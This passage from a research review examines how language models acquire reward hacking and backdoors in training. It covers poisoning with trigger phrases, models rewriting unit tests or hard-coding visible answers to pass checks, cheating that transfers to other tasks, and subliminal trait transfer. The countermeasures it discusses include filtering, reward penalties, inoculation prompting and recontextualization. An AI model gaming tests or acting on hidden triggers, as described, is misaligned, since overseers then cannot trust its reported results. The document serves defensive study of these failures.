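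Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, reached the opposite conclusion. They studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. In their experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters write gibberish after the trigger, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Mixing in 100,000 harmless examples instead of 1,000 made little difference.

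Khalifa and colleagues suggest that their models needed a higher share because they were much smaller. This explanation is weak because Souly and colleagues' smallest model had only 600 million parameters. The trigger is probably more important, since clean examples without it don't conflict with a rule about what to do when it appears. In Countdown-Code the prompts all look alike, so each cheat conflicts with about 80 honest responses to similar prompts.

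Clean examples can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The outputs were lists of numbers with no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists for other users answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and everyone else in English. Training for the same number of steps without the ordinary lists had no such effect.

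Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. If the bad examples are the only data, the task and the trigger always appear together, and training attributes the behaviour mostly to the task. Clean examples of the same task show that the trigger makes the difference. In the model, the share of the behaviour that carries over to new prompts with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/B + c/(a + sG))

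B is the number of bad examples and G the number of clean ones. The similarity s runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that differs only in lacking the trigger. The constants a and c reflect how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with s = 1, 5,000 bad examples give an L of 3 per cent on their own, 63 per cent with 5,000 clean examples and 76 per cent with 100,000. With only 50 bad examples, L can't exceed about 3 per cent however much clean data there is. The number of bad examples therefore limits L, and the contrast with clean data determines how close L gets to that limit.

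One experiment used examples of reward hacking. The bad examples had a system prompt that told the model to care only about passing the grading script, and the clean ones had an ordinary system prompt. Every dataset had 970 examples. Under the grading-script prompt, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7 per cent of the time when all 970 examples were bad, and 15.7 per cent of the time when only about 194 (20 per cent) were. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate was 4.5 per cent, close to the untrained model's. These figures are each run's highest rate, averaged over three runs, so they may overstate the effect somewhat.

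A developer who finds cheats in a dataset should therefore check whether the prompts that produced them share a distinguishing feature. A low share of cheats offers some protection if they don't, but if they do, adding clean data may only hide the problem from tests that leave out that feature. In Countdown-Code, the feature could be puzzle difficulty, because o4-mini cheated when its search failed. Honest solutions to easy puzzles might then do little to counteract the cheats on hard ones, but nobody has tested this.

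### Transfer to other tasks

Khalifa and colleagues next tested their models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They showed the models up to three tests for each problem and hid the rest. They then used GPT-5-nano to look for solutions that cheated by hard-coding the visible answers. In one example, the task was to write a function that adds up squares, and the model wrote one that returned 6 for the first visible input, 14 for the second and 0 for everything else.

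| Model | Before training | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

The percentages are shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests. Qwen3-8B's share rose from 3 per cent after SFT to 17 per cent after reinforcement learning. On harder LeetCode problems, the three models' shares ended between 10 and 14 per cent. The judge's labels had moderate to substantial agreement with human labels, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the increases on HumanEval are large.

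In the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always cheated by rewriting the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done in the SFT data. On HumanEval, the models hard-coded answers instead. They seem to have learned a general tendency to do whatever passes the tests, as well as a specific trick. However, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learns to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, so its result provides little evidence about the effect of the SFT data.

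In an earlier experiment, best-of-n selection itself produced transfer. Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets of multiple-choice questions with flawed rewards. For example, some questions rewarded agreement with the user's mistaken belief, and others rewarded whichever answer the grader had said would score highest. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five responses per prompt, and the researchers added the highest-scoring one to the training data, giving 100 examples from each set.

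On four other sets of questions, the model then cheated 2.6 times as often as before. The smallest increase was 1 percentage point, on questions about an email assistant that could hide a complaint about itself. The largest was 19 points, on questions that involved choosing between good code and code written only to pass a faulty test. The model also referred more often in its written reasoning to how someone would evaluate its answer.

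In that experiment, the flawed answer scored higher than the honest one, so selection directly favoured it, whereas the Countdown-Code filter treats a cheat and an honest solution alike. When flawed answers score higher, repeated rounds of selection and training can make them much more common, as they can with features that learned scorers overrate.

The experiment was an extreme case because every training prompt rewarded the flawed answer. Fine-tuning in general may also have caused some of the increase. In a related test, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that fine-tuning on honest and helpful answers usually increased cheating too, though by less.

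Neither experiment resembles the training of a leading model. Countdown-Code uses models with at most 8 billion parameters and one artificial environment, in which cheating takes a single obvious edit. Its prompt asks for both files back and tells the model that it earns a reward only if the test passes, which could encourage tampering. Flawed rewards do occur in commercial training, though. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company undid three days of reinforcement learning on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking. The company later flagged over 10 per cent of its training environments for reward hacking, broken tasks and other faults. That evidence concerns reinforcement learning, so it remains unknown whether a small share of cheats in SFT data has the same effect on much larger models.

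### Countermeasures and their costs

Khalifa and colleagues tried several countermeasures on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All of them brought cheating below 20 per cent, but their effects on honest performance varied widely.

| Countermeasure | What it requires | Puzzles solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Remove cheats before SFT | one exact check of every response | about 78%, the highest of all |
| Reduce the reward for cheats | tamper detection throughout reinforcement learning | recovers and keeps improving |
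| Mild instruction not to change the test | a longer prompt | levels off near 40% |
| Strict instruction not to change the test | a longer prompt | falls to zero |
| Describe the loophole in training prompts only | a longer training prompt | falls early, then partly recovers |

Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for cheating to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, which is still more than an honest failure earns. If one response of eight cheats and the rest fail, GRPO cancels the reduction when it divides by the standard deviation, and the cheat has an advantage of 2.6 at all three settings. The penalty can therefore discourage cheating only on puzzles that the model also solves honestly some of the time. This limitation probably matters little here, since the model learned to solve most puzzles, but it could matter more on a harder task. Some cheating also carried over to other problems. With larger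 penalties, the cheating rate on HumanEval fell from 38 to 15 per cent, still well above the 3 per cent before training.

Inoculation prompting, the last method in the table, adds text about the loophole to the prompt during training and leaves it out afterwards. The model cheated nearly all the time during training but almost never once the text was removed. However, Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that such a prompt can become a trigger for misaligned answers. In their reward-hacking experiment, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 10 per cent of the time when given a similar prompt it had never seen, compared with 5.0 per cent for the untrained model.

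Removing the cheating answers before SFT worked best and has to be done only once. It wouldn't help with a model such as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovers cheating during reinforcement learning. A model can also learn to cheat from data that contain no cheating answers. The filter needs an exact check that the model can't alter. Countdown-Code has one because arithmetic is easy to verify, but most software tasks don't. Having people review flagged cases isn't fully reliable either. At Anthropic, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left the faulty environments in use for longer.

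## Cheating learned from data without cheating answers

Removing the cheats before SFT was the most effective countermeasure that Khalifa and colleagues tried, but it works only if a dataset without cheating answers can't teach cheating. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) trained a model only on honest solutions that it had written itself, and the model then cheated more than before.

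### 146 honest solutions

The tasks are short programming problems. Each prompt includes several test cases, one of which is wrong. For example, one problem asks for the smallest of three integers, but a test gives 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. A correct function fails that test, so the model can pass it only by special-casing, which means writing code that checks for the test's input and returns its wrong answer. Azarbal and colleagues count this as cheating.

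They first sampled solutions from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with a system prompt instructing it to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, because otherwise it would get no reward. A language model acting as judge classified 28 per cent of the solutions as cheating. For the training set, they sampled ten solutions to each problem and kept one of the honest ones at random. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on these solutions with the system prompt removed. They also trained a control model on honest solutions with the system prompt kept.

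Sampling ten solutions per problem keeps the filtered data from being skewed towards problems on which the model is unlikely to cheat. If the model cheats 80 per cent of the time on a problem, a single sample has a 20 per cent chance of being honest, but ten samples have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one honest solution.

Azarbal also checked the data by hand, looking most closely at solutions whose reasoning contained words such as "incorrect" or "test", and found two or three cheats that the judge had missed. These would have made up between 1 and 2 per cent of the dataset's 146 examples, about the same share as the cheats in Countdown-Code. The effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked between an honest and a special-cased program and no judge was needed. Cheats that the judge missed are therefore unlikely to explain the effect.

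On new problems of the same kind, the model trained without the system prompt cheated significantly more often than the original GPT-4o mini. The control model cheated less often than the original, as one would expect after training on honest solutions.

Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on the honest solutions, with the prompt that encouraged cheating removed, produced nearly as much cheating as training only on cheats. However, the model trained on cheats saw them with that prompt in place, which makes the comparison less striking. Keeping the prompt in place is much like inoculation prompting, which Khalifa and colleagues used to keep cheating from appearing under ordinary prompts. When Azarbal and colleagues removed the prompt from the cheating examples too, the model cheated more than under any other condition.

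### What the filter leaves in the data

The filter checks only the final program, but SFT also trains the model on the reasoning before it. A language model examined the reasoning in the 146 solutions and classified 50 per cent as mentioning the test cases, 32 per cent as stating an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent as noting that one of them was wrong. In the problem about the smallest integer, the model considered whether it "could build a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations". After more than a hundred words of reasoning, it wrote a correct two-line function. The SFT loss counts every token equally, so most of what the model learned from this example was how to reason about the problem.

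Most of the reasoning is less suspicious than this. Azarbal drew ten solutions at random and judged seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious. In one of the suspicious solutions, the model planned to return a wrong value to pass a test but then wrote correct code. Language models usually act on their stated plans, so a model that learns to write such plans may well carry them out.

The formula for best-of-n selection with a pass-or-fail check shows why removing the prompt matters. Let s be the encouraging system prompt, and suppose that 72 per cent of solutions are honest on every problem. The training data then follow the distribution p(y|x, s) restricted to honest solutions. If s stays in the prompt, the KL divergence between this target and the model's starting point is log(1/0.72), or 0.33, and all of it comes from dropping the cheats. If s is removed, the divergence becomes

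0.33 + average of log[ p(y|x, s) / p(y|x) ] over the honest solutions

The second term measures how much the prompt changed the honest solutions. Training reduces it by making the model behave as if the prompt were still there. Suppose a phrase about passing the tests has a probability of 0.5 with the prompt, which adds 0.69 to the loss, and 0.05 without it, which adds 3.0. The model then has much more to learn from the phrase when the prompt is removed.

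The honest programs in the data therefore discourage cheating, but the reasoning makes the model consider it more often. The net result can depend on the model. Suppose training halves the chance that a model cheats once it has thought about the tests, from 60 to 30 per cent. Training also makes the model think about the tests more often when the prompt is removed.

| Share of solutions that cheat | Before training | Prompt kept | Prompt removed |
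|---|---|---|---|
| Model that rarely thinks about the tests | 10% × 60% = 6% | 10% × 30% = 3% | 40% × 30% = 12% |
| Model that usually does | 90% × 60% = 54% | 90% × 30% = 27% | 100% × 30% = 30% |

Azarbal and colleagues found this pattern when they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o mini's honest solutions. GPT-4o cheated more after training with the prompt removed than it had before. Cheating fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had high rates to begin with. But all of these models cheated more than copies trained on the same solutions with the prompt in place.

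### How far the result extends

The effect depends on the mismatch between the two prompts. In the control, training on honest solutions written under the encouraging prompt did not increase cheating when that prompt stayed in place during training. Azarbal and colleagues say their procedure is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today, since developers don't normally ask for cheating and then remove the request during training.

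Milder mismatches are common. STaR's hints and PACE's corrections both give the model the correct answer during sampling but not during training. The removed text doesn't encourage cheating, but the same calculation applies, so the model may learn to reason as if it already knew the answer. That would fit the faulty reasoning that Singh and colleagues got when they tried STaR's hints.

The experiment also covers only one kind of task, and training stopped after SFT, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning would amplify the habit, as it did in Countdown-Code, or remove it.

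More generally, a model can cheat even if its training never rewarded cheating. In a later comment on a model that cheated in tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, Azarbal argued that this didn't prove training had rewarded cheating. Training that correctly rewards persistence could also lead to cheating, if the model keeps trying at a task it can't solve honestly. Neither explanation has direct evidence in this case.

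### Subliminal learning

The reasoning in the data may not be the only way a model learns to cheat. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that models can pick up traits from data that seems unrelated to them. They told a model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. After discarding any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy chose owls as its favourite animal much more often than before.

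Another of their experiments is closer to rejection sampling. A model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems. The researchers kept only responses with correct answers and no sign of misalignment in the reasoning. A model trained on these still became misaligned, while models trained on reasoning from aligned teachers did not. Neither language-model classifiers nor manual inspection could reliably find the trait in the data.

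The transfer generally requires the two models to share a starting point. Number sequences from GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Cloud and colleagues prove that one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher if both start from the same weights.

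That proof doesn't establish how strong the trait will be after full training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect fragile in open-weight models. It appeared when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. After training on numbers from a model told to love wolves, one Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the system prompt matched the one in training, and in 12.9 per cent with no system prompt.

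GPT-4o mini's solutions raised cheating above the control in every model, including those with a different origin from GPT-4o mini. Subliminal learning should have little effect on those models, so the readable content of the reasoning probably accounts for a good part of the increase. All the models came from OpenAI, however, and a test on another company's model would be more convincing. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o mini itself, so subliminal learning may have contributed there.

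Training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, would help separate the two, but Azarbal and colleagues didn't run that control. Azarbal later suggested having a different model rewrite the reasoning, but noted that the two are hard to separate because any subliminal signal may be mostly in the reasoning.

### Records and checks on the reasoning

Nobody could tell from the 146 programs that the model had written them under a prompt that encouraged cheating. A developer who stores the full prompt and the model version with each rollout can at least find and remove everything that came from a bad prompt or a misaligned model later. Keeping these records matters most when several teams reuse the same pool of rollouts.

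When n is large, checking the reasoning as well as the answer leaves few problems without a suitable solution. If 72 per cent of solutions are honest and half of those don't mention the tests, each sample has a 36 per cent chance of being suitable. Ten samples then yield at least one suitable solution for 99 per cent of problems, assuming that chance is the same for every problem. Azarbal predicted that halving the share of solutions that mention the tests would reduce the effect by 40 per cent in GPT-4o mini and by 70 per cent in the other models. The predicted reduction is smaller for GPT-4o mini because part of the effect may be subliminal, and such a filter would miss that part.

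A filter for suspicious phrases would discard solutions that correctly point out a faulty test, which is useful behaviour, and keep those whose reasoning doesn't mention the problem.

Developers could instead leave the reasoning out of the loss. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) found that this worked better than training on the whole output when teaching a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to call tools. In the cheating experiment, the model would learn to write honest code even after considering a cheat, but it would get no training in how to reason. Developers could also cut parts of the reasoning. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) identifies stretches of reasoning in correct responses that make the trained model worse, and shows that removing them without changing the answer can improve SFT. Neither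 paper tested the effect on cheating.

### Reversing the prompt change

If a prompt that encourages cheating leaves traces in honest solutions, a prompt that discourages cheating should leave useful traces in the responses it produces. Azarbal, Gillioz and several colleagues later tested this idea with a method they call recontextualization. They sample responses with a prompt that discourages the bad behaviour, then train on those responses with a prompt that permits or requests it.

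Two of their experiments used best-of-n selection with a flawed verifier, followed by SFT on GPT-4.1 mini. In the first, users revealed a crude scoring rule, such as a count of keywords, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring of 50 responses under that rule. A judge then rated from 0 to 10 how much the trained model exploited such rules. Using the same prompt for sampling and training increased exploitation, even when that prompt discouraged it. Sampling with a discouraging prompt and training with an encouraging one lowered the rating by 0.34 points. Sampling with an encouraging prompt and training with a discouraging one, as in the original experiment, raised it by 1.3 to 1.85 points.

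The second experiment used programming problems with three tests each, one of them wrong, and selected solutions by how many tests they passed. Ordinary training raised cheating to about 33 per cent. When the researchers sampled solutions with an instruction never to hard-code the tests, then trained the model on them with an instruction to do anything to pass the tests, it cheated about 11 per cent of the time and solved more than 53 per cent of problems correctly.

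Clarke and colleagues' results on backdoors suggest that the encouraging text could in principle become a trigger. In the first experiment, a request to exploit the rule increased exploitation, but the recontextualized model still scored 2.22, compared with 3.97 after ordinary training.

Recontextualization is less useful when the verifier is good. In online reinforcement learning with a lie detector that caught 95 per cent of lies, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2 to 4.4 per cent. Recontextualization reduced it only to 6.0 per cent and gave a slightly lower true reward. With a detector that caught 70 per cent of lies, ordinary training increased deception by as much as 48.6 percentage points, while one recontextualized version reduced it by 1.7 points.

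Recontextualization can also make models worse at following instructions, probably because it trains them on honest responses to prompts that ask for lies. In the experiments with the weaker detector, accuracy on an instruction-following test started at 0.68. It stayed near 0.65 with ordinary training and fell to about 0.51 in the worst recontextualized run.
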